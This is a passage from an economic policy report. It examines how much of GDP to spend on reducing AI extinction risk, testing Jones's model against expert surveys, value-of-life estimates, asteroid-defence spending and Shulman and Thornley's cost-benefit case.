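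The results at higher risks also assume that the same spending removes more risk. Jones defines effectiveness as a fraction of the risk, so spending a full year's GDP removes 0.25 percentage points when the risk is 1% and 2.5 points when it is 10%. That may be right if the risk is high because developers are neglecting fairly cheap precautions. If the risk is high because the problem is very hard, the same money might remove a smaller fraction of it, and the shares in the table would be too high.

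At a 1% risk, a smaller programme could still be worth its cost, because the zero in the table depends on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. Jones considers $100 billion a year easy to justify. Over ten years, that would cost each American about $2,900, and at a VSL of $10 million it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.97%. In his risk function, the same money lowers the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points, roughly a third of what is needed. But he set that function by guessing the effect of spending a full year's GDP, about 31 times as much money, and the first trillion dollars could easily reduce the risk by three times as much as the function predicts.

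## Which parameters drive the optimal share

The optimal share depends on a few parameters, several of which are guesses. Jones changes one at a time, keeps the others at their baseline values, and solves the model again. In the table, the two columns after the assumptions show his published results. The last two apply the correction from the previous section, which counts what people pay in every year of spending.

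| Assumption changed | Optimal share, Jones | Mitigable risk removed, Jones | Return on the first dollar, every year charged | Optimal share, every year charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 67% | $0.42 | 0% |
| Baseline risk δ0 = 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% | $0.21 | 0% |
| Baseline risk δ0 = 2% | 23.2% | 80% | $0.85 | 0% |
| Mitigable share φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 33% | $0.17 | 0% |
| Mitigable share φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 76% | $0.68 | 0% |
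| Effectiveness ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% | $0.14 | 0% |
| Effectiveness ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% | $0.98 | 0% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 44% | $0.21 | 0% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 75% | $0.63 | 0% |
| Time of perils T = 5 years | 16.9% | 44% | $0.52 | 0% |
| Time of perils T = 20 years | 10.2% | 76% | $0.26 | 0% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 87% | $1.55 | 4.9% |

*The last two columns are own calculations from the March 2025 equations.*

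Halving either the baseline risk or the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives an optimal share of 8.3%, because these two parameters and the mitigable share affect the result only through their product. Over the ranges in the table, quadrupling either the risk or the mitigable share adds about 15 percentage points to the optimal share.

The time of perils has a weaker effect on the annual share. People spend less each year if the danger is 20 years away than if it is five years away, but they spend for longer, so the total rises from 85% of one year's GDP at five years to 204% at 20 years (own calculation). When the model counts spending in every year, spreading it out no longer makes safety cheaper. A later danger then only lowers the return on spending, because people have fewer years of life left to protect when it comes.

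Jones does not vary θ or the discount factor, but neither has much effect on the optimal share. Under his accounting, the share is 18.0% with θ = 1 and 14.2% with θ = 3. Discounting the benefit at 3% a year instead of 1%, with the VSL unchanged, gives 13.6% (own calculations).

### Why more effective spending can mean less of it

Raising ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove, increases the optimal share and then reduces it. Under Jones's accounting, the share is zero when ξ is below 0.15, 7.2% at 0.2, and 13.6% at 0.3. It peaks at 15.9% when ξ is a little under 0.5, then falls to 12.5% at 0.8 and 6.9% at 0.99. Jones published the 7.2% and 12.5% figures, and the rest are this report's calculations.

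The optimal share first rises and then falls as ξ increases. At low values of ξ, spending reduces risk so little that people soon prefer to keep their money. At high values, the first dollars remove most of the risk that can be mitigated, so further spending adds little. With ξ = 0.8, spending 12.5% of GDP a year already removes 87% of the mitigable risk, and a larger budget could only reduce the remaining 13%. A low optimal share can therefore mean either that mitigation barely works or that it works so well that a small programme is enough. Raising the baseline risk or the share of it that can be mitigated does not cause a similar fall in the optimal share, because either change makes every dollar of spending more valuable.

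When the model counts the cost of spending in every year, spending is worthwhile only if ξ is above about 0.81. The optimal share is then 1.4% of GDP at ξ = 0.9 and 2.2% at ξ = 0.99. Raising φ alone is never enough, because even if spending could remove the whole 1% risk, the first dollar would return only 85 cents. For spending to be worthwhile, the VSL would have to be about $24 million, well above any value that US departments use (own calculations).

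### The case with future generations

In the one case that still justifies spending after the correction, Jones values a life in the future generation at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because its members would lose a whole life and not half of one. He calls this equivalent to tripling the value of the future, but tripling would give an optimal share of 27.4%, while his published figure of 29.5% implies a factor of about 3.67. He probably values living people's lives at 135 years of consumption, reduced from 180 to account for the ten years that pass before the danger, but adds twice the full 180 for the future generation. The total, 495, is 3.67 times 135 (own calculations).

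With a simple tripling and every year charged, the optimal share would be 2.7% instead of 4.9% (own calculation). Both results depend on the moral weight given to people who do not exist yet, which is separate from the size of the risk.

### Where the tests stop

Jones's optimal share stays above 5% of GDP in every variation partly because he tests the mitigable share of the risk and the effectiveness of spending only down to 0.2. That is not far above the levels at which his own accounting gives an optimal share of zero.

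He also changes only one assumption at a time. Four of his cases reduce the value of spending: a risk of 0.5%, a mitigable share of 0.2, an effectiveness of 0.2 and a VSL of $5 million. Combining any two of these gives an optimal share of zero, except for the low risk with the low VSL, which gives 0.6% (own calculations under his accounting). Such combinations are plausible, since a reader who doubts that the risk is as high as 1% may well doubt that money can do much about it.

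### The simulations

Jones runs 10 million simulations that vary five parameters at once, drawing each at random from a range in which every value is equally likely. The baseline risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the mitigable share from 0 to 1, the effectiveness from 0 to 0.99, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million and the time of perils from 5 to 20 years. He then repeats the simulations with one future generation included, and again with a baseline risk of up to 10%.

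| Simulation | Average optimal share | Draws with zero spending | Draws with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, no future generations | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0–10%, no future generations | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

*Jones's published results, with his own accounting of the cost.*

In the first simulation, the optimal share is above zero but below 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of draws, because it rises steeply past the threshold.

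The 65.1% depends on the ranges that Jones chose, so it should not be read as the probability that society should spend at least 1% of GDP. When he raises the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the figure rises to 86.5% without any new evidence about AI. His range for ξ is also a strong assumption about how effective spending is. If all values from 0 to 0.99 are equally likely, there is a 90% chance that spending a year's GDP removes more than a tenth of the mitigable risk. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% were treated as equally plausible instead, the optimal spending would be zero far more often.

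The average of 8.1% is also limited because each draw gives the best budget for a society that knows its parameters, whereas a real society has to choose one budget without knowing them. Suppose money is equally likely to be able to remove all of the risk or none of it, with the other parameters at their baseline values. Under Jones's accounting, the best budgets in the two cases are 23.2% and 0%, which average 11.6%. But a society that doesn't know which case it is in should spend 15.8%, because the expected benefit of each dollar is the same as if money could certainly remove half of the risk (own calculations).

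If the input ranges reflected people's actual uncertainty and the model counted the cost of spending in every year, the first dollar would return 52 cents on average, so it would be best to spend nothing. If the range for the risk instead went up to 10%, the first dollar would return about $2.60 (own calculations, from the average effect over the ranges). The range chosen for the risk can therefore determine on its own whether any spending is worthwhile, and the risk is the only input with survey data.

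### What the surveys measure

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

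AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, asked about such outcomes in four ways. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth. Jones cites both figures.

In September 2026, the group published a newer round of answers, collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Across three versions of the question, which drew 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

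Yet none of these figures is an estimate of δ0, the extinction risk over about ten years without any mitigation. The survey question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so the probability of extinction alone must be lower. But researchers presumably assumed some future safety work when they answered, and without that work the risk would be higher than they said.

The biggest gap is in the time horizon. The general question has no deadline, and one of the other versions covers the next 100 years. If spread evenly over a century, a 10% risk would be about 1% in any one decade, a 5% risk would be 0.5%, and even the newer mean of 18.3% would be only 2.0% (own calculations). All three are below the 2.4% at which spending becomes worthwhile when the model includes the cost of every year.

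Spreading the risk evenly probably understates the danger in the coming decades, since few people expect AI to be as dangerous in 2100 as in the years when it first overtakes humans. According to Portfolio, the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people is now 2042, down from 2047 in the 2023 survey. That is still after Jones's ten-year period ends, so on the researchers' timeline much of the danger would fall outside it.

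Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next ten years at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

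These estimates cover the same period as the model, and a 10% risk would justify spending 15.8% of GDP if the spending is charged in every year. But they come from two prominent people who are worried about AI, and others with similar experience disagree widely. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in a series of video interviews, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at around half. The organisers found interviewees through their own contacts and acknowledge that the sample is not representative.

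### How far to trust the answers

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered an adapted version of the survey question. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to who chooses to attend such an event, along with changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress.

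AI Impacts contacted researchers directly, which avoids the worst of this problem. Still, it got answers from only about 10% of the 19,874 addresses it wrote to for the newest round, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. People who already worry about AI may be more willing to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a possible bias in the other direction, that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Their optimism could make them expect powerful AI sooner without making them more afraid of it.

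The wording of the survey questions matters too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He argued that many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In another survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry when asked an open question about their concerns, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports. Someone can think that a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening, so this does not contradict the 5% or 10%. But it suggests that many respondents had not thought about the probability until they had to estimate it for a survey.

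In the newest survey, the researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task is 2042, but their median date for the automation of every occupation is 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event. If rewording a question can move the answer by 56 years, it is hard to rely on the difference between 1% and 5% in answers to a question about extinction.

Lashkari adds that people tend to overstate very small probabilities, a bias he calls probability compression. Someone who considers extinction barely possible may therefore write 1% or 5%. This could decide the result, because optimal spending in the corrected model is zero at a 2% risk and 8.3% of GDP at 5%.

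Even if the survey answers were reliable, one would have to choose between the median and the mean. The expected benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, so the mean is the right one to use if each researcher is equally likely to be correct. The mean is 18%, far above the median, because a minority give very high answers. If 18% is the risk over ten years, the optimal spending is 22% of GDP a year, with the cost counted in every year (own calculation). The surveys are thus consistent with anything from no spending to more than a fifth of GDP, depending mainly on when the danger comes.

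### How much risk the money removes

One can at least ask researchers for their opinion on the baseline risk. The mitigable share and the effectiveness of spending are harder to estimate, and Jones had no data on either.

Researchers cannot measure how much safety research lowers the probability of extinction by counting outcomes, as regulators can when they compare deaths in cars with and without airbags. They can measure intermediate results, such as how often an AI system breaks its rules in a test. But estimating how much a better test result lowers the probability of extinction still requires a judgement about how behaviour in the test relates to a catastrophe.

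Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents in the newest AI Impacts survey wanted more or much more AI safety research. Most of them presumably believe that it helps, but they did not say how much risk another billion dollars would remove. Someone can also want more research in a small field without thinking the field could usefully spend 1% of GDP.

The mitigable share, φ, may also differ between kinds of danger. In his slides, Jones distinguishes "bad actors", who might use AI to design a lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks, from an "alien intelligence" more powerful than people. Money has fairly obvious uses against the virus, including better detection and faster vaccine production. Spending against a superior intelligence would have to fund research that might fail, and φ could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1.

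Lashkari questions whether mitigation can be separated from AI development. He notes that most of the proposals in a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers would affect how companies build AI. If safety comes from slowing development down, a single value for ξ has little meaning, because the same risk reduction could require almost no public spending but sacrifice a great deal of growth.

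Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risks, without relying on the interests of far-future generations. Their approach also requires an estimate of how much risk each programme would remove.

Caution about unknown probabilities could raise the optimal share or reduce it to zero, depending on which parameters are in doubt. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which in his formula means judging each choice by the worst set of probabilities one considers possible. If only the size of the risk is in doubt, the worst case is a high risk, which calls for more spending. If φ is also in doubt, the worst case is a high risk that money cannot reduce, and the best choice is to spend nothing (own reasoning from his formula).

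A better reason to start before the evidence arrives is that early spending can produce some of it. Lashkari points out that people learn about the likely disaster while they are deciding what to do, whereas Jones's agent chooses once. A two-year programme to test whether certain safety methods work could save a lot of money later, or show that a much larger programme is justified. Jones's model leaves out the value of that information, which would justify a modest first step more easily than a commitment to spend several per cent of GDP for ten years.

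### The shape of the risk function

The optimal share also depends heavily on the formula that links spending to risk. It can be exactly zero in Jones's model only because his exponential function limits the effect of the first dollar on risk.

The optimal share can change with the formula that links spending to risk, even when the assumed effect of spending a full year's GDP stays the same. Let z be total spending over the period, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's baseline, the fraction of the mitigable risk that remains is 0.5^z. Suppose it is 0.5^√z instead. Both formulas leave half of the mitigable risk after a full year's GDP is spent, but the first small part of the spending reduces risk much more under the square-root formula. Spending one hundredth of a year's GDP removes 6.7% of the mitigable risk, compared with 0.7% in the baseline.

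With the square root, the first dollars are so productive that some spending is worthwhile however small the risk. In the baseline with every year charged, the optimal share is 0.34% of GDP, or about $106 billion a year, instead of zero. With a baseline risk of only 0.1%, optimal spending is about $1.3 billion a year (own calculations). The $106 billion happens to be close to the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify.

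The square root is only an illustration, and there is no more evidence for it than for the exponential. Early spending could be very productive if AI companies are skipping cheap precautions because outsiders would bear most of the harm. It could be less productive if companies have already taken the cheapest precautions, because further spending would then go to more expensive ones.

Whether the optimal share is zero depends on how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. Even a precise estimate of ξ would not settle this, because the two formulas agree when spending equals a full year's GDP but differ by a factor of nearly ten when it equals 1% of GDP.

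### A break-even test

Even without the formula, one can calculate how much a programme must reduce risk to be worth its cost. Spending 1% of US GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion, or about $9,000 per person. At a VSL of $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9%. That threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 310,000 expected deaths among Americans.

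A programme a tenth as large, costing 0.1% of GDP a year, needs to lower the risk by only 0.009 percentage points. The table compares these requirements with the reductions the two formulas give at the baseline values, where the total risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it.

| Annual spending for ten years | Cost per person | Reduction needed (percentage points) | Reduction with the exponential | Reduction with the square root |
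|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of GDP ($3.1 billion) | $90 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.011 |
| 0.1% of GDP ($31 billion) | $900 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| 1% of GDP ($310 billion) | $9,000 | 0.09 | 0.033 | 0.098 |
| 10% of GDP ($3.1 trillion) | $91,000 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*All figures are own calculations, with a VSL of $10 million and no discounting.*

Under the exponential formula, every programme in the table achieves about a third of the risk reduction it needs. Under the square-root formula, the smallest programme achieves about 12 times the reduction it needs, and the programme costing 1% of GDP achieves just enough. The programme costing 10% of GDP fails under both formulas. At a 1% risk, it would fail under any formula, because it would have to remove 0.9 percentage points of risk and only 0.5 can be removed.

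The required risk reduction is smaller when the value placed on a life is higher. For the programme costing 1% of GDP, it falls from 0.09 to 0.064 percentage points with the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life of $14.2 million. It rises to 0.13 points if one starts from $10 million and lowers that value for age and discounting as Jones does (own calculations). These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about what the money would achieve.

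The test cannot identify the best programme, but someone with a view about AI safety can judge how much of the risk a programme would remove much more easily than they can estimate ξ. If the extinction risk over the decade is 10%, spending 1% of GDP a year needs to remove less than a hundredth of it to pass. The required share is about an eleventh if the risk is 1% and nine-tenths if it is 0.1%.

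## Whether the value of a statistical life fits extinction

The break-even test assigns $10 million to each death that a programme prevents on average. That figure comes from choices about jobs and cars, in which one person accepts or avoids a small risk while everyone else lives on. Jones applies it to an event in which everyone dies together. As Chevalier points out, he has to assume that the loss from human extinction equals the sum of the losses from individual deaths. She grants that this assumption has precedent, but thinks it may not match what societies have shown they will pay to prevent extinction.

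### What the sum of individual deaths leaves out

Measured by the value of a statistical life (VSL), a catastrophe that killed 99% of Americans would be 99% as bad as one that killed them all. Many people think the deaths of the last 1% would account for far more than 1% of the loss, because survivors could have descendants and carry on with science, art and whatever else people hope will outlast them. If they are right, the VSL understates the loss from extinction.

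It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Because the answers varied so much with the prompt, people probably have no settled view of how much they would pay for humanity's survival.

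The VSL could also be wrong for extinction because researchers often derive it from risks of about 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times smaller than Jones's 1%. People pay less for each unit of safety when the total payment is a noticeable share of their income, but as calculated earlier, this effect is modest if they can spread the payments over ten years.

A bigger difference is that somebody who pays for AI safety research gets no more protection than somebody who doesn't, so people may refuse to pay what safety is worth to them unless others pay too. Somebody who buys a smoke detector, by contrast, lowers the risk in their own home. Chevalier calls this appropriability. It also applied to Covid-19, since people who stayed at home reduced their own risk most and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first.

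According to a standard argument, which Shulman and Thornley set out in a footnote, people's concern for their families and friends does not raise the VSL for extinction, even though they would die too. People who care about others mind the costs those others bear as well as the dangers they face, and if everyone pays for the programme, the two concerns cancel out. Concern for future generations does not cancel out, because they would not pay for it.

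In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome objects to pricing lives by willingness to pay unless the analyst adjusts for a dollar being worth more to a poor person. The EPA makes no such adjustment in its 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions. It relies on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Broome writes that this criterion was discredited 70 years ago. Jones's model uses a representative agent, so it leaves out differences between rich and poor. In a real country, spending several per cent of GDP on safety would hurt much more if the poor paid for it.

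### Asteroid defence as a test

Chevalier looks at asteroids to find out what governments actually pay to avoid extinction. A large asteroid could kill everyone, as one perhaps killed the dinosaurs, and a smaller one could destroy a city. It may be impossible to predict until very late where a smaller one would land, so a country that deflects asteroids protects other countries as well as itself. AI safety work also protects other countries, but people understand much better how to stop an asteroid than how to make AI safe. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city.

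In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. Her calculation uses a generous total of $3 billion.

Chevalier then estimates how much this money reduced the risk. An impact that NASA would describe as a "possible collapse of civilization" has a probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year. A city-killer has a probability of about 1 in 20,000 a year and a 2% chance of hitting the United States, based on the country's share of the Earth's surface. The combined risk to the country is 2.4 in a million per year, and she guesses that the programme has permanently halved it. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk of death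 by 1.2 in 100,000, which for 340 million people means about 4,080 expected deaths avoided (own multiplication). Dividing $3 billion by this number gives an implied value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

A low cost per life saved shows that a government places a low value on lives only if it declines to save more lives at a similar cost. Airbags cost about $1.2 million per life saved, but that doesn't mean Americans value their lives at only that much. Chevalier assumes constant returns, so another $3 billion would remove the other half of the risk. A government that knows this and still declines to spend the money must value the 4,080 lives it would save at less than $0.75 million each. If returns diminish, the next dollar would save fewer lives than the average dollar did, and the government may have stopped at a sensible point. Chevalier acknowledges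 this, and adds that the implied value would also be higher if DART succeeded beyond expectations or if one counted future monitoring costs. She still thinks that spending is probably low.

Her other assumptions affect the result as well:

| Change to Chevalier's calculation | Implied value per life |
|---|---|
| None | $0.74 million |
| City-killers left out | $1.2 million |
| City-killers left out, and half of Americans survive a collapse of civilization | $2.5 million |
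| Programme removes 5% of the risk, not half | $7.4 million |
| City-killers left out, and programme removes 5% of the risk | $12 million |
| Protection lasts 50 years at no further cost | $0.15 million |
| City-killers left out, and all 8 billion people counted | $0.05 million |

*Own calculations. Chevalier rounds the first figure to $0.75 million.*

About 40% of the risk she counts comes from city-killers, asteroids that would destroy a city but not kill 340 million people. The assumed halving of the risk matters more, and she presents it as a guess. DART moved a small asteroid, which is weak evidence that anyone could deflect one large enough to end civilization. If the programme has removed a twentieth of the risk instead of half, American spending is in line with Jones's benchmark. The asteroid test therefore has the same weakness as Jones's model, since both depend on how much the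 spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

The last two rows support the opposite conclusion. Chevalier calls the reduction in risk permanent but counts only ten years of it. If the protection needs $300 million of spending every year, the period makes no difference, because each year's spending saves about 408 expected American lives at $0.74 million each. Counting people in other countries lowers the implied value to about $50,000 per life. Avoiding so low a value requires assuming that the programme achieved very little or that the United States gives foreigners' lives almost no weight.

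Europe spends a similar share of its income, while other countries spend almost nothing. The European Space Agency's Hera mission, launched in 2024 to examine the asteroid that DART hit, cost about $398 million over several years. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States. Estimates of the VSL in Europe are also about half as high.

### Why governments might spend so little

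The public does not seem to oppose asteroid defence. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which only 9% of American adults said NASA should not do it, while 60% wanted it to be the agency's highest priority. She considers several other explanations, with different implications for Jones's numbers.

Some philosophers doubt that extinction is bad at all, and people in general may regard it as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. If people do, the VSL is the wrong price for extinction risk, and governments that spend little are doing what their citizens want.

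Alternatively, people may care a lot about extinction but have trouble judging small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians. Low spending would then be a mistake, not evidence against the VSL. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because the probability is subjective and voters cannot tell whether a government is spending enough. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

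Countries may also be free-riding, each leaving the others to pay. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a government that counts only American lives ignores about 96% of the people its safety spending could protect (own calculation). Other countries have the same incentive, and most have even less reason to act alone. Chevalier fears that the problem is worse for AI than for asteroids, where free-riding only leaves the risk higher than it could be. If the United States reduced the risk by restricting AI development, other countries could see an opportunity to push ahead, especially poorer ones with more to gain from the immediate economic benefits. This could cancel out part of the safety that Americans had paid for.

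She notes that cooperation is possible. Europe designed Hera to study the results of an American mission, and NASA appointed scientists to take part. But attempts to cooperate on AI governance were still new and controversial when she wrote. She considers research on institutions that could raise the money a priority.

Chevalier calls Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI, seemingly incontrovertible, and she does not think that low spending on asteroids refutes his argument. His figures may be correct for what governments should spend if the harm of extinction is the sum of the individual lives lost. The asteroid budget shows what governments actually spend, and spending the amounts Jones calculates would take far more sacrifice and political will than any government has shown.

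### Unknown probabilities and slower development

Lashkari asks in his slides whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals, and connects the question to the difference between an individual's aims and a society's. A society may want to continue existing, and studies of wages in dangerous jobs would not measure how much that is worth.

He also lists AI catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of fulfilment from work. A method that counts only deaths gives these no weight. Part of the 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts survey may refer to such outcomes, since the question includes permanent disempowerment.

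VSL studies also use data on people who face risks with known frequencies, such as deaths per 100,000 workers. Nobody has a comparable number for AI, which is why Lashkari raises ambiguity aversion. Suppose a government considers every risk from 1% to 10% possible and the VSL is $10 million. With every year charged, it should spend 15.8% of GDP if it plans for the highest risk and nothing if it plans for the lowest (own application of the earlier results).

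Lashkari sketches a model to show how learning over time could enter the decision. Each year, society chooses how much to spend on safety and how intensively to use AI, and pays for both out of the same output. He does not solve the model, but he refers to Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who find, in Jones's summary, that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, so waiting for more information has a value that multiplying a probability by a price per life does not capture.

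The VSL also applies to deaths that result from delaying AI. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would reduce that number by a tenth, a one-year delay would lead to about 300,000 deaths, roughly the expected number of American deaths from a 0.09 percentage point increase in extinction risk (own hypothetical calculation). Most of the people who died because of the delay would be old and would lose fewer years than the average victim of extinction. Still, anyone who uses the VSL to justify slowing AI down has to count these deaths too. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development. If he is right, comparing deaths from delay with deaths from extinction matters more than the budget for safety research.

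### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Shulman and Thornley accept valuing extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and argue that this is enough to justify far more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if only people alive today count. When their 2024 working paper appeared, Shulman was an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Some of the people they disagree with also want to prevent catastrophes. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue for prevention by pointing to the enormous number of people who might otherwise never live.

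They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their estimates of risk over the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. These combine to 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since at least five-ninths of humanity would die, and some people will die of other causes first, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

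Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the decade, costing less than $400 billion, and assume it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the package would save about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today.

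These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. If they also use the department's main VSL for 2021, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. But if lives are valued at $100,000 per year of healthy life, a measure health economists use, the 0.1-point reduction in the cautious case is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs.

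Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. The itemised costs add up to $319.6 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. That is about $1 billion a year, or 0.003% of American GDP, while the whole $400 billion package comes to about 0.13% a year (own calculations). Their argument therefore supports a large increase on a small budget, but it is no evidence for spending 1% of GDP or more, as Jones suggests. Under their cautious assumptions, the AI spending would need to lower the risk by less than 0.002 percentage points to pay for itself (own calculation).

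The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's risk estimate is probably too high, because it counts all of Ord's 10% as catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Ord's figure covers any AI catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential, which could include a takeover that most people survive.

A reader raised other objections in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. One was that the same package would do about 25 times worse in the United Kingdom, which has a fifth of the American population and values a life at about a fifth as much. This somewhat overstates the difference for the cautious calculation, since Britain's £2 million per life is more than a third of $7 million. Even so, the package would cost Britain about eight times what it is worth to the British (own calculation).

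The same reader pointed out that a government should judge each part of the package separately. In the cautious version, the package returns an average of $1.60 per dollar. If half of the money produced 80% of the benefit, the other half would return only about 65 cents per dollar, and the government should not spend it (this report's example). The reader also noted that cost-benefit analysts usually distrust large programmes with speculative benefits.

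Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis would have to deal with the parts separately, but thought that each could plausibly pass under more realistic assumptions. He also argued that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. He suggested that smaller countries share the cost. The paper gives the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. The reader replied that international agreements are hard to reach. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a counterexample. American analysts had found that the United States would benefit from acting alone, and more if others joined.

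### Adding future generations

Jones includes future people by adding a term to V, the value of the years after the danger. The term is the number of future people who count, as a multiple of the present population, times the value of each of their lives. When he counts one future generation, the optimal share of GDP to spend is 29.5%.

Jones describes this as a "quite limited" degree of altruism. Future people may well be richer and live longer, but he leaves out both possibilities to be conservative. Above all, he counts only as many future people as there are people alive now. With a constant population and lives of 80 years, that covers roughly the next 80 years of births. Jones cites Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, who write about potentially trillions of future people. One trillion is about 125 times the present population (own calculations).

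The optimal share depends heavily on how many future generations people give weight to. With every year charged and the other values at their baseline, the first dollar is worth spending once people give full weight to about two-thirds of one future generation. The optimal share rises from 2.7% of GDP for one generation, as before, to 24% for ten and 46% for a hundred. These figures are this report's own calculations, which simply add twice V for each generation.

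Shulman and Thornley write that the longtermist argument "overshoots", referring to results like the last two. They think no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it. The reader on the forum objected to their term, "democratically unacceptable", arguing that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, as some did in ending slavery, so the real obstacle is that voters would not tolerate the cost. Thornley answered that he had no objection to persuading voters, but that it would also be wrong for a government to go far beyond what living people are willing to pay for future generations. *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom* makes the related argument that policy makers need public input on such value judgements because cost-benefit analysis cannot settle them.

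Shulman and Thornley would therefore ask living people how much they want to contribute for the sake of the future, and add that amount to the ordinary benefits. In their example, $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough to build extensive refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

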